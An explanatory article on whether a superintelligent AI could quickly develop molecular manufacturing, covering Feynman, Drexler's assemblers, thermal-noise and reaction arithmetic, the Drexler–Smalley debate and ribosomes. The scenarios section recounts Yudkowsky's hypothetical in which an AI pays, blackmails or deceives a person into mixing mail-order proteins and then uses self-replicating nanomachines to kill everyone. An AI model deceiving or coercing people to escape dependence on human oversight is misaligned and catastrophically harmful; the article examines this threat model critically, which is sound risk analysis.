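# Could advanced AI develop molecular manufacturing quickly?

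## What is molecular manufacturing, and what is AI expected to do with it?

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making things. Machines that are themselves precise to the atom would guide reactive molecules to chosen places and bond them there, one after another, until the product was complete. Proponents expect such machines to make very strong materials, very small computers and copies of themselves. Nobody has built one. Physicists learned to move single atoms about on a surface around 1990, and the first report of mechanosynthesis with carbon came only in 2026. (Mechanosynthesis means making or breaking a chosen chemical bond by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules.)

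Molecular manufacturing comes up in debates about AI because some people who study AI's risks expect a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work, to develop the technology soon after such an AI is built. Some of them say weeks, others a few years. Whether they are right matters because an AI with machines that could copy themselves using air and sunlight would no longer depend on human factories or workers.

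### From Feynman to Drexler

Most histories of molecular manufacturing begin with a lecture that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at the California Institute of Technology on 29 December 1959. In the transcript, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960), he first argues that the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fit on the head of a pin if shrunk 25,000 times, and that even the smallest printed dot would still be 32 metal atoms across.

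Feynman then turns to machines. An operator's levers would drive a set of mechanical hands at a quarter of normal size. Those hands would build quarter-size tools and ten more sets of hands at one-sixteenth of normal size, and so on down. At 1/4,000 of full size, a lathe would use one 64-billionth of the material in an ordinary lathe, so a billion of them would use less than 2 percent. Feynman acknowledges that engineers would have to recover their precision at every level, and that very small parts would cling to each other. A nut would not drop off its bolt, because at that size stickiness outweighs gravity.

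He asked only near the end whether people could one day arrange individual atoms. He said the principles of physics "do not speak against the possibility of maneuvering things atom by atom." He set one limit, that nobody can put atoms into a chemically unstable arrangement. He also joked that by the time physicists could build any molecule to order, chemists would have learned to do it anyway.

Feynman's lecture may not have had much influence on nanotechnology. Toumey (2008), in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, cites a listener who recalled that the audience was generally amused, since most of them thought Feynman was trying to be funny. Toumey raises the possibility that Feynman resembles Gregor Mendel, who discovered the laws of heredity first but did not influence the people who rediscovered them. He also counts five places where Feynman says that no law of physics forbids something,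 then admits that he does not know how to do it. This gap between what physics permits and what anyone knows how to do recurs throughout the later argument about AI.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler took up the idea of building things atom by atom in a 1981 technical paper on molecular engineering and a popular 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*. His central device is the molecular assembler. The chemistry paper *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* defines it as a device that guides chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. Enough assemblers working together, given instructions, could in principle build more assemblers.

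Drexler's main technical work, *Nanosystems* (1992), is a work of exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out what could be built before the means of building it exist. His favoured material is diamondoid, a stiff material whose atoms are linked by a dense network of strong bonds, as in diamond. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* describes one of the designs he explored, a planetary gear of about 3,500 atoms. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Drexler's computers work by sliding diamond rods past one another. He chose rods because in 1992 they were easier to analyse than electric circuits. Four years later, he and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle analysed a more ambitious computer and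 calculated that it would produce 10,000 times less heat per operation, though their assumptions were less cautious.

These are drawings and calculations, but such work can be right. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. In 1903 he worked out that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked this example because it came true, and nobody has a full list of the exploratory designs that failed.

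Most of what shops and industry now call nanotechnology is not molecular manufacturing. According to *The History of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology*, the Japanese scientist Norio Taniguchi coined the word in 1974 for the processing of materials by single atoms or molecules. It came to cover nearly anything very small, including the mineral particles in sunscreen and the carbon tubes that stiffen sports equipment. Manufacturers make these materials either by breaking down bulk material or by letting atoms and molecules gather into clumps, tubes and films. They control the average size and shape of trillions of particles, but no machine puts each atom in a chosen place.

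Toumey recounts that Drexler complained this usage had debased the word. In 2000 President Clinton quoted Feynman's question about arranging atoms one by one when he presented his National Nanotechnology Initiative. In 2003 Drexler was in a bitter public exchange with the Nobel chemist Richard Smalley. Smalley credited *Engines of Creation* with getting him interested in the field, but he thought the kind of assemblers Drexler described could not work.

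### Atoms, bonds and heat

Feynman's dot was 80 angstroms wide, or 32 metal atoms across, so each atom was about 2.5 angstroms wide. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, or 10 angstroms, so a metal atom is about a quarter of a nanometre across. Proteins, the working parts of living cells, are chains of small molecules called amino acids, each with roughly 10 to 25 atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares say in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that insulin has around 800 atoms and haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, has about 10,000. The ribosome, the machine in every cell that makes proteins, has more than 100,000. A human red blood cell is about 7,000 nanometres across and contains around 280 million haemoglobin molecules.

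So Drexler's gear would have about a third as many atoms as haemoglobin. Nature already works at this scale. Kay and Leigh (2015) point out in *Rise of the Molecular Machines* that cells use molecular machines to move cargo, harvest light and copy their genes. Drexler's proposal is new in how the parts would hold together.

The strongest ordinary link between atoms is the covalent bond, in which two atoms share electrons. Breaking one between two carbon atoms takes about half an attojoule (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule). Covalent bonds link a protein's chain along its length, but the protein works only when the chain is folded into the right shape. Many much weaker attractions between parts of the chain that lie close together do most of the holding. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that these attractions are at least ten times weaker than a covalent bond, and possibly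 hundreds or thousands of times weaker.

This matters because molecules at room temperature constantly jostle, with a typical energy, which physicists write as kT, of about 0.004 attojoules. The chance that random motion gathers an amount of energy E in one place at a given instant falls off as e^(−E/kT). For the energy needed to break the carbon bond, E/kT is above 120, and the chance is less than one in 10^50. For an attraction ten times weaker, E/kT is about 12, and the chance is around six in a million. Atoms in a molecule vibrate about 10^13 times a second, so by this rough estimate a single weak contact breaks tens of millions of times a second, while the carbon bond would last many times the present age of the universe.

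Many weak contacts hold a folded protein in shape. When one breaks, the others keep the parts close enough for it to re-form. Heating the protein by a few tens of degrees makes it unfold, as happens when an egg is boiled. The same heating has almost no effect on diamond, though a sufficiently reactive molecule can still attack its surface.

There are two broad ways to put parts together under these conditions. In self-assembly, heat moves molecules around at random until mutual attraction holds them in place, so the parts need shapes that stick only where they should. Ordinary chemistry also relies on random motion, but with less control. Feynman's chemist "mixes this and that, and he shakes it, and he fiddles around," and usually gets his molecule after much difficulty. In mechanosynthesis, a machine brings each reactive molecule to its spot, so the machine's position determines where the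 reaction happens, and molecules should not collide in the wrong place.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the methods to building with LEGO. Chemical reactions are like shaking a bag of bricks hard and seeing what sticks. Making proteins is like joining ready-made sets by hand, because a ribosome reads genetic instructions and adds amino acids one at a time in the order given. This controls the sequence exactly, but each amino acid arrives as a fixed group of atoms. Mechanosynthesis would be like placing single bricks. The comparison leaves out the sceptics' worry that atoms, unlike LEGO bricks, move around and stick to whatever is handling them. It also hides how much a cell relies on the first two methods together, since once the ribosome has finished a chain, the chain has to fold without a machine to position its parts.

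### The scenarios

The best-known account of how an AI would develop molecular manufacturing is Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). It begins with how fast a mind could think. The fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second, and each signal between them uses more than a million times the minimum energy that physics requires. Yudkowsky argues that a mind could therefore run a million times faster than a human one without being larger or hotter, which would let it do a year of thinking every 31 seconds.

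An AI that thinks much faster than people might still be able to act only as fast as the people carrying out its orders. Yudkowsky compares this to human civilisation being locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move at microns per second. Everyone in the box would look for the quickest way to get faster arms. Drexler had analysed molecular manipulators that would perform more than a million operations a second, so Yudkowsky sees molecular manufacturing as the natural goal for such an AI.

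His path has five steps. The AI first learns enough about how proteins fold to write DNA sequences whose proteins will do particular jobs together. It emails the sequences to commercial laboratories, which make the molecules and post them back. It then pays, blackmails or deceives someone into mixing the vials under conditions it specifies. The proteins join up in the liquid into a primitive machine which, like a ribosome, accepts instructions from outside, perhaps as patterns of sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. That machine builds a better one, which builds a better one still. Engineers call this process of using existing tools to make a crude machine that helps to make the next one bootstrapping.

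Yudkowsky imagined that all this would take "on the order of a week" from when the AI could first solve the protein problem. Some laboratories at the time claimed a 72-hour turnaround, so with delivery, a week allows one round of orders and perhaps a hurried second. The proteins would have to work more or less the first time, so the AI would have to do nearly all the learning internally before ordering them.

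He hedged this scenario more than people who repeat it tend to. He called it "strictly something I am thinking of" and warned in the same chapter that every added detail makes a story less probable. He was more confident that a mind with 19,500 subjective years to spend on the problem (his figure for a week at a millionfold speed) would find a way at least as good, even if this one were blocked.

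He described this sequence more than once. In a version quoted by the blogger titotal in a sceptical investigation, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), the mail-order proteins form an artificial ribosome that responds to sound. The ribosome makes second-stage machines, which make third-stage machines, which make diamondoid ones. This version shows most clearly why the scenario needs several generations. Laboratories can supply proteins on order, but proteins are soft and work in water, so each generation has to be stiffer and more precise than the last until the machines can place carbon atoms directly.

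Most people in AI safety know the short version in Yudkowsky's 2022 *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. In his scenario, the AI gets on to the internet, orders proteins, and persuades somebody to mix them in a beaker, which produces a "first-stage nanofactory" that builds the actual nanomachines. These copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air, spread through the atmosphere, and kill everyone at once. He gives no timetable. He calls the story his "lower-bound model", meaning that a real superintelligence should do at least this well.

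Since 2008, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 had learned to predict the folded shapes of proteins, and Yudkowsky noted that critics had stopped telling him the folding problem might be too hard even for a superintelligence. Predicting the shape of a given protein is still a different task from designing a set of new proteins that work together as a machine. Yudkowsky also now argued explicitly that training an AI through a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would be impractical, so any AI that succeeded would have to carry over skills it had learned on other problems.

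Yudkowsky and Soares gave the argument at greater length in the 2025 supplement. Ribosomes can make only proteins, but proteins already help to build other things, such as bone and wood. An AI could design proteins that act as tools for working with stronger materials, then use those tools to make smaller and more exact ones. They assume a mind at least 10,000 times faster than a human, which would do about 190 years of thinking in a week. This is a hundredth of the speed-up in the 2008 chapter. Their main claim is that developing the technology looks "mostly like a cognitive challenge", and that experiments and testing need not take very long. They present this as their best guess and say that early smarter-than-human AIs might not be up to it. Their book does not depend on this argument, although its ending includes artificial ribosomes and tiny molecular machines, as they explain in *Why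 did you write the ending in the way that you did?*.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent new technologies and design their own successors. She expects molecular nanotechnology, or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light, "a year or two into this process". Epoch AI quotes her as an example of a common view, which it separates into two claims. The first is that AI systems that automate AI research will quickly become far better than human experts, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second is that enough such systems could then build technologies of this kind within a couple of years. Epoch AI objects that almost nobody has tried to estimate how hard any of those technologies is to build.

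*The future will be weirder than that* argues that humanity would surely achieve molecular nanotechnology with another 500 years of progress, so AI with a hundredfold speed-up might do it in about five years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, suggests that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. That would be enough if molecular manufacturing is 80 years away at the human pace, but not if it is 400 years away. The five-year estimate also assumes that none of the 500 years would be spent waiting for experiments that faster thinking could not speed up.

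Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario is the fastest, at about a week, followed by Cotra's year or two and then the five-year estimate. If laboratory work sets the pace and AI mainly helps people plan it, development would take decades. These estimates don't all start from the same point. Yudkowsky's starts when a single very fast mind can design proteins at will, and Cotra's starts when a large population of AI agents has begun to improve itself, so someone could accept both. Most of the disagreement is about what takes up the time after the starting point, especially how much of the work is thinking.

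### Five links in the claim

All the fast versions depend on the same chain of claims.

1. **Molecular manufacturing is physically possible.** Machines can place reactive molecules accurately enough, despite heat and stickiness, and go on doing it without wrecking themselves.
2. **An AI could design it.** It could work out the parts and the reactions largely by calculation, before any of them exists.
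3. **Someone could build the first machine with today's tools.** There is a route from protein orders, microscopes or ordinary chemistry to a crude machine that can make a better one.
4. **Experiments would cause little delay.** What the AI cannot calculate, it can learn in a few quick trials.
5. **The result would grow fast.** The first machines weigh next to nothing, so they have to multiply before they matter.

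How quickly self-replicating machines could reach industrial scale depends on how fast they copy themselves. A machine with the mass of a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, would need about 80 doublings to become a million tonnes of machines. That would take a little over three days at one doubling an hour, the rate Yudkowsky and Soares take from *Nanosystems*, but about 80 years at one doubling a year.

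Each link needs to be tested separately, because people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. Feynman's remark about the principles of physics bears on the first link but not the fourth, and AlphaFold bears on part of the second. Someone who expects molecular manufacturing a few decades after superintelligence can drop the fourth link and accept quite slow growth in the fifth, but the one-week version needs all five in their strongest form.

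If, for illustration, each of the five links has an 80 percent chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, all five hold about a third of the time. This applies Yudkowsky's own warning about detailed stories to his scenario. He would answer that a superintelligence has many designs and routes to choose from, so the failure of any one matters little. That is a fair reply for the second and third links, where there may be thousands of options nobody has looked at. It doesn't help with the first, because a wider search can't find a machine that carries a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and releases it there if no such machine is possible.

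## Do the laws of physics allow it?

*Nanosystems*, which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), makes the fullest case that the laws of physics allow molecular manufacturing. It opens with a list of capabilities Drexler considered physically possible, which Rintamaki (2024) reproduces in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*. Machines would position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, and each would carry out more than a million operations a second. A complete system would assemble a kilogram of products in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours) and could double its own machinery in the same time.

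Most of these figures rest on textbook physics, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to check the important ones. His critics mostly accept the arithmetic but dispute the assumptions behind it.

### Holding a molecule still

A machine arm at room temperature never stops trembling. For small movements the arm acts as a spring, so pushing its tip sideways by a distance x takes an energy of ½k_s·x², where k_s is the arm's stiffness in newtons per metre. Heat gives any springy motion of this kind an average energy of ½kT in each direction. Setting the two equal gives

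σ² = kT/k_s, and so σ = √(kT/k_s),

where σ is the tip's typical distance from its resting place in one direction. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. For an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ² is 4.14 × 10⁻²² square metres and σ is about 0.02 nanometres. That is roughly an eighth of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

The error rate from this wobble depends on what counts as a miss. Neighbouring sites on a common diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart, so we can assume that a molecule lands in the wrong place whenever the tip is more than half that distance off target. Pushing the arm that far takes an energy E of about 0.08 attojoules, or 19 times kT. If the arm is equally stiff in both sideways directions, the chance of finding it at least that far out is e^(−E/kT), or about five in a billion. This chance falls exponentially as stiffness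 increases, so a small change in stiffness changes the error rate a lot.

| Stiffness at the tip | Typical wobble | Chance of a misplaced molecule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 N/m | 0.064 nm | about 1 in 7 |
| 5 N/m | 0.029 nm | about 1 in 15,000 |
| 10 N/m | 0.020 nm | about 1 in 200 million |
| 20 N/m | 0.014 nm | about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁶ |

These error rates assume that only heat moves the tip, with no shaking from the machine's motors, and that the molecule would react equally readily at the right site and the wrong one, though real chemistry could favour either. Most importantly, the stiffness must be measured across everything between the base of the arm and the reacting atom. If a 10 N/m arm ends in a molecular tool that is also 10 N/m stiff, the two act like springs in a row, with a combined stiffness of 5 N/m, and the error rate rises from 1 in 200 million to 1 in 15,000.

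The error rate a machine can tolerate depends on its size. Drexler's simplest assembler has about 20 million atoms, and according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), it could tolerate one error in 10⁸ operations. At one operation per atom, about four in five copies would then contain no errors. Drexler expected mature systems to reach one error in 10¹⁵. Under the table's assumptions, that requires a stiffness of about 18 N/m, and at that level other kinds of error would probably matter more than wobble.

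A small arm can be this stiff if it is made of the right material. A solid diamond rod 100 nanometres long and 30 thick would have a sideways stiffness of roughly 120 N/m at its tip, enough to allow for joints and a hollow core. Folded proteins are a few hundred times softer than diamond, so the same rod made of protein would have a stiffness below 1 N/m and would put a large share of its molecules in the wrong place. This is why Drexler's plans lead to diamondoid, and why a crude protein machine cannot do the same job just by working more slowly.

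Freitas (1999) argues in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* that quantum mechanics does not make atoms too fuzzy to place, because the fuzziness is mainly in the electrons, while the heavy nucleus gives the atom as a whole a fairly definite position. With the mass and bond stiffness he uses, the quantum spread of a carbon atom in a single bond is about 0.004 nanometres, a fifth of the thermal wobble of the 10 N/m arm.

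The physicist Richard Jones, whose book *Soft Machines* (2004) is the best-known criticism of Drexler by a specialist in small soft structures, raised thermal noise as one of several objections. He thought engineers would do better to exploit the jostling, as living cells do, than to fight it with rigid parts. Rintamaki thinks Drexler had already dealt rigorously with positional uncertainty in *Nanosystems*. The arithmetic supports Rintamaki on this narrow point, since a stiff enough arm does hold its tip still. But the wobble formula has no bearing on Jones's preference for soft machines, which is a judgment about which kind would be easier to make.

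### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Holding a molecule over the right spot doesn't help if the wrong reaction follows. This was the central issue in Drexler's dispute with Smalley. The dispute's two famous phrases were already in use in 1997, when a scientist interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* named "fat fingers and sticky fingers" as the two obstacles to a universal assembler. He also described the idea's supporters as a fan club. Smalley took the argument to a wide readership in September 2001 with Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, in which he said Drexler's tiny robots would never arrive.

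When a reaction moves one atom, perhaps ten nearby atoms shift as well, in a space about a nanometre across. Smalley argued that a robot would need a separate finger to control each of them, and that the fingers, also made of atoms, could not all fit. This was the fat fingers problem. His sticky fingers objection was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

Drexler answered with open letters, and in December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange of four letters between him and Smalley. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the exchange. Drexler's main reply was that nobody had proposed such fingers. Since his first paper in 1981, he had described machines that position reactive molecules and let the individual atoms behave as they do in any reaction. The atoms stay bonded to their neighbours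 while the molecules meet, so nothing else has to grip them. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes have no fingers either.

Smalley agreed that assemblers could do precise chemistry if they used something like an enzyme, but he asked where the enzymes would come from and how the machine would detect a damaged one. He also argued that enzymes work only in water, so they cannot build anything that water attacks. Biology makes wood and bone, but not steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler meant an enzyme-like chemistry without water, Smalley wrote, it was "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries."

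Drexler then said that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together in a dry interior. He described two ways positioning could replace a solvent or an enzyme. A machine can hold two molecules in the best orientation while their natural vibrations knock them together more than a trillion times a second, and chemical groups fixed beside the reacting site can imitate the effect of a surrounding liquid. Positioning also prevents most side reactions by keeping molecules apart unless they are meant to react.

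Smalley was not persuaded. He compared the idea to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He argued that a robot arm would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions, and the arm controls only a few of them. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way.

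Rintamaki believes that Drexler won the debate, and he clearly did on the "fat fingers" objection, which assumed a requirement that Drexler had not proposed and that chemistry does not impose. By 2003 experimenters had also moved single xenon atoms with a microscope tip and removed and replaced single silicon atoms. Smalley's claim that a liquid is necessary was also weak, because factories grow diamond films from hot gas without a liquid, a process Drexler cited in his reply.

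Sticky fingers is a more serious problem, but calculation gives a design rule for dealing with it. An atom passes from the tool to the product if it binds more strongly to the product. At thermal equilibrium, the chance that it stays on the tool is e^(−ΔE/kT), where ΔE is the difference between the two binding energies. For a failure rate of one in 10¹⁵, ΔE has to be at least 0.14 attojoules, about a quarter of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. This is demanding but not absurd. Drexler also proposed loosening the tool's grip mechanically. In one of his reactions, a tool tipped with a reactive carbon compound pushes its end carbon into a strained double bond on the workpiece. A double bond still joins the tool to that carbon, so the tool turns 90 degrees to break the weaker half of this bond, then pulls away to break the rest.

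The reaction also has to be quick. Every reaction has a barrier, an amount of energy the molecules must gather before they can react, which sets how fast the reaction runs at a given temperature. Suppose the machine performs a million steps a second and holds each pair of molecules together for a tenth of a microsecond. At 10¹³ vibrations a second, the pair has a million chances to react. For the reaction to fail less than once in 10¹⁵ steps, the barrier must be below about 0.04 attojoules. Many ordinary laboratory reactions have a barrier of 0.14 attojoules and would take about half a minute. Pressing the molecules together helps, since a force of one nanonewton acting over 0.1 nanometres supplies 0.1 attojoules, which would make such a reaction fast enough. Otherwise the machine has to use very reactive molecules, which would also react with almost anything else that touched them.

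The debate therefore leaves open how long Smalley's list is. Drexler argued that it must be long, because chemists working in liquids and with hot gases already make an enormous range of structures, and control over position can only add to what they do. But he limited his promise of speed and reliability to "suitably chosen reactants", and neither man could say how many suitable reactants exist. In the online essay *For FAI* (short for "friendly AI"), a writer trained in materials science raises a similar doubt, that moving single atoms means climbing steep and complicated energy curves. The curves are less steep than that suggests, because a tool does not have to supply the whole energy of the old bond if a new one forms as the old one breaks. But the worry that they are complicated is fair, and Smalley shared it.

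The first mechanosynthesis with carbon, reported in 2026, showed that carbon is among the elements whose bonds a machine can make or break by controlling position. This rules out the strongest reading of Smalley's claim. The result doesn't show that there are enough such elements to build a machine, and the laboratory success rate is far below what Drexler's factory would need.

### Speed, friction and heat

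A factory with very small parts could be fast because small parts travel shorter distances. If an arm a metre long swings back and forth once a second, an arm a millionth as long whose tip moves at the same speed swings a million times a second. Drexler told Smalley that a factory's output per kilogram of machinery rises by the same factor.

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so one arm placing a million atoms a second would take more than a trillion years to build a kilogram of diamond. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) therefore describes a factory in which a great many tiny fabricators make small pieces, which are joined into larger and larger blocks. To make a kilogram in 10,000 seconds, a factory would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ arms working at that speed. Rintamaki says the arm Drexler designed in *Nanosystems* has 4 million atoms, so all the arms together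 would weigh 0.4 grams. Even if the computers, conveyors and pumps weighed a thousand times as much as the arms, the factory would weigh about 400 grams and would make its own weight in a little over an hour.

Even if Drexler's estimate of arm speed were a thousand times too high, the factory could still make its own weight in about 46 days, which would be remarkably fast by the standards of any existing industry.

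Heat could be a tighter limit. If each of the 5 × 10²⁵ steps wasted 0.1 attojoules, the factory would give off about 500 watts, as much as a small electric heater. If friction in the gears and bearings raised the waste to 10 attojoules a step, about 20 times the energy of a carbon bond, the factory would give off 50 kilowatts. Drexler calculated that finely branching coolant channels could carry 100 kilowatts out of a cubic centimetre, so by his estimate even this factory could be cooled. Running the machinery more slowly could also reduce the heat. When friction acts like drag in a liquid, its force is proportional to speed, so running ten times slower cuts the energy wasted in each step tenfold and the power a hundredfold. The 50-kilowatt factory would then give off 500 watts and take 28 hours to make a kilogram.

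Jones doubted that friction would behave so well. Small machines have a lot of surface area for their volume, and surfaces in contact attract each other. If atoms on one surface catch on atoms of the other and then spring free, each catch wastes a fixed amount of energy, no matter how slowly the parts move.

Drexler's answer was to choose surfaces that do not fit together. For example, a shaft with 11 evenly spaced bumps around its edge could turn inside a sleeve with 14. At any moment some bumps are climbing while others are descending, so their pushes nearly cancel, and in a full turn the shaft meets 154 tiny obstacles instead of a few large ones. *Nanosystems* has sections on such bearings and on the energy they lose as vibration. The principle is sound, and physicists have since measured very low friction between sheets of graphite turned out of step with each other. It works only while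 both surfaces stay stiff, clean and close to their designed shape. A single stray molecule in the gap, or one atom out of place on the shaft, would add a bump that nothing cancels. The 2026 experiments did not test friction, because they used a probe to place carbon on a surface and did not slide one finished part against another.

### Keeping the machine in shape and clean

Jones also questioned whether the parts would keep their designed structure. An atom inside a diamond bonds to four neighbours, but one at a freshly cut surface has unused bonds, and surface atoms tend to shift and pair up with each other. In a large crystal this affects only a thin outer layer, but in a diamond cube two nanometres wide, roughly half of the 1,400 atoms are at the surface. Many of Drexler's parts are also sheets of diamondoid bent into rings, and the strain stores energy that could help the atoms rearrange.

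The usual remedy is to cap the loose bonds with hydrogen, which makes a diamond surface much less reactive. Drexler could also reply that a designer needs only the stable shapes. But the standard for stability is high. Suppose a machine of 20 million atoms has to last a year, and each atom has one possible way of slipping into a wrong arrangement. With 10¹³ tries a second per atom, at least one atom will probably slip within the year if the energy barrier is below about 0.27 attojoules. An unstrained carbon bond is well above this limit, at about half an attojoule. However, a single weak spot could make the machine fail, so the designer has to be sure that no easier path exists anywhere in it. Calculating one path can be enough to show that a part fails, but showing that it lasts requires a search of every path that matters. How far computers can do this depends on how accurate the methods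 of quantum chemistry are.

Radiation would damage even a perfectly stable design. Natural background radiation deposits about a thousandth of a joule a year in each kilogram of matter. If every 10 attojoules disables one spot, an assembler of 20 million atoms would be hit about once in 25,000 years, but a kilogram of machinery would be hit around three million times a second. A factory of this kind therefore needs spare parts and a way to work around broken ones. Drexler gave this answer to Smalley's question about damage, and Phoenix worked out reliability under radiation as part of his design. Engineers already build computer systems that keep running when components fail, so this objection is one of the easier ones to answer in theory.

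Keeping the inside clean is harder, because the reactive molecules that give quick, reliable reactions would also react with oxygen or water. Drexler's simplest assembler is a box about 100 nanometres on a side. Filled with ordinary air, it would hold about 25,000 gas molecules. A single oxygen molecule inside would strike a given atomic site about 6,000 times a second. If a reactive site stays exposed for a microsecond, the chance of a hit is about 0.6 percent, but the machine can tolerate only one error in 10⁸.

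So the interior has to be almost perfectly empty, while raw material constantly comes in from a dirty outside world. Jones regarded this feed-through problem as one of the most difficult. Drexler's solution is a series of rotating wheels set into the wall, with pockets around the rim shaped to fit one kind of molecule. A pocket picks up its molecule outside, carries it through the wall and releases it inside. If each wheel lets through one wrong molecule for every thousand right ones, five wheels let through one in 10¹⁵, assuming the mistakes are independent. But a contaminant of nearly the same shape as the wanted molecule would pass the later wheels about as easily as the first.

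Patches of reactive material on the inner walls could also absorb stray molecules. If one percent of the wall did this, most strays would be caught within about a hundred bounces, long before they reached one particular site. However, every extra wheel uses energy and space, and pockets that bind molecules tightly enough to be selective also release them slowly. None of this breaks a physical law, but nobody has built even one of these wheels. The 2026 experiments do not test the objection, because a laboratory can pump out a large steel chamber around its microscope, whereas an assembler has to keep itself clean while taking in raw material.

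### What a calculation can and cannot settle

Drexler knew that what he called theoretical applied science needed a defence, so he included an appendix on its methods in *Nanosystems*. The appendix covers upper and lower limits to performance, whether a product can be manufactured, and how a designer can be confident without knowing every detail.

The method works best for lower limits. The If Anyone Builds It supplement, by Yudkowsky and Soares, discusses a good example from Feynman's lecture. Feynman allowed 100 atoms for each bit of information and calculated that every book ever written would fit into a speck of dust 1/200 of an inch wide. He did not know how anyone would store a bit in 100 atoms, but he knew that DNA uses about 50, so his estimate was conservative. Memory cards have since come within a factor of about 57 of the total capacity he calculated, although they are larger than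 his speck.

Drexler applied the same approach to machines. If a stiff arm made of ordinary diamond can hold a molecule to within 0.02 nanometres, the laws of physics allow that accuracy, and a better engineer may find a cleverer way to achieve it. Nanowerk's *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* argues from this that familiar components can add up to surprising results, since most inventions need no new physics. That is true of inventions in general, but components that cause no problems alone may cause them together. Fast reactions need very reactive molecules, those molecules need an almost perfect vacuum, and the vacuum needs an elaborate sorting system that has to fit in the same tiny box as the other parts and share their limited energy supply. Drexler's separate estimates leave generous margins at most of these points, but they do not prove that one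 machine can have all the margins at once.

Feynman could also point to DNA, which already stored information at the density he needed. There is no comparable working example for Drexler's diamondoid machines. Ribosomes are the closest, but they are soft and work in water.

Phoenix wrote that his paper had established that the factory design "should be capable of duplicating itself." A designer can show on paper that the parts list is complete and that the power and time add up. But whether a part keeps its shape, whether anyone can make it and how long it runs depend on the particular part, and one overlooked reaction can change any of these. Freitas and Merkle acknowledge this, and begin their own list, *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, by saying that a great many challenges must be overcome just to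 demonstrate feasibility.

The sceptics' arguments have limits too. To show that molecular manufacturing is impossible, Smalley would have had to rule out every design, but he ruled out one that Drexler had not proposed. He also took Drexler's failure to give a working strategy as a silent admission that the idea could not work, which does not follow. Jones was more careful. According to a reader's comment on *For FAI*, his position is that Drexler's technology is possible in theory but would be very hard to develop. The reader adds that a superintelligence might find it easier.

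Jones's last objection is that there is no route from present tools to the finished machine. Drexler outlined one in *Nanosystems*, working backwards from diamondoid factories to simpler assemblers, then to softer machines working in liquid, and finally to building blocks that people could put together using chemistry or microscopes. He told Smalley that progress in protein engineering, chemistry and microscopy all counted as steps along this route. The book's physics does little to show whether the tools made at each step could carry out the next, and even less to show how long the steps would take. Rintamaki thinks the mathematics holds up well enough to be interesting even if the real machines turn out slower and weaker than promised, but found only a handful of relevant experiments in the three decades after the book. Drexler asked for an independent scientific review of the whole idea,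 and official bodies later looked at its feasibility.

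## What does biology prove?

Every living cell contains molecular machines that follow instructions, and every dividing cell makes a second set. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves already exist as algae. They are right, so such machines are possible, but people disagree about how much we can conclude from this about machines built from stiffer materials than cells use.

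### How a ribosome works

The ribosome is the closest thing in nature to Drexler's assembler, because it brings reactive molecules together in the order its instructions specify. *Molecular Biology of the Cell* (Alberts, Johnson and Lewis, 2002), a standard textbook, describes it in detail. The instructions arrive as a strand of RNA, a copy of a gene in a four-letter chemical alphabet. The ribosome reads the letters three at a time, and each of the 64 possible triplets stands for one of the 20 common amino acids or for "stop".

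Small adaptor molecules called transfer RNAs carry the amino acids. An enzyme attaches an amino acid to one end of each transfer RNA, and the other end pairs with a triplet that codes for that amino acid. Many of these enzymes have a second pocket that the right amino acid cannot enter but similar, wrong ones can. The enzyme cuts off the wrong ones there, which reduces loading mistakes to about one in 40,000.

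The ribosome then repeats a short cycle. An adaptor carrying the next amino acid arrives and, if its letters match the next RNA triplet, binds beside the adaptor that holds the unfinished chain. The chain breaks away from its old adaptor and bonds to the new amino acid. The ribosome then changes shape, which moves the adaptors and the RNA along by one triplet. The adaptors reach the ribosome by random motion, but the ribosome then determines which two molecules react.

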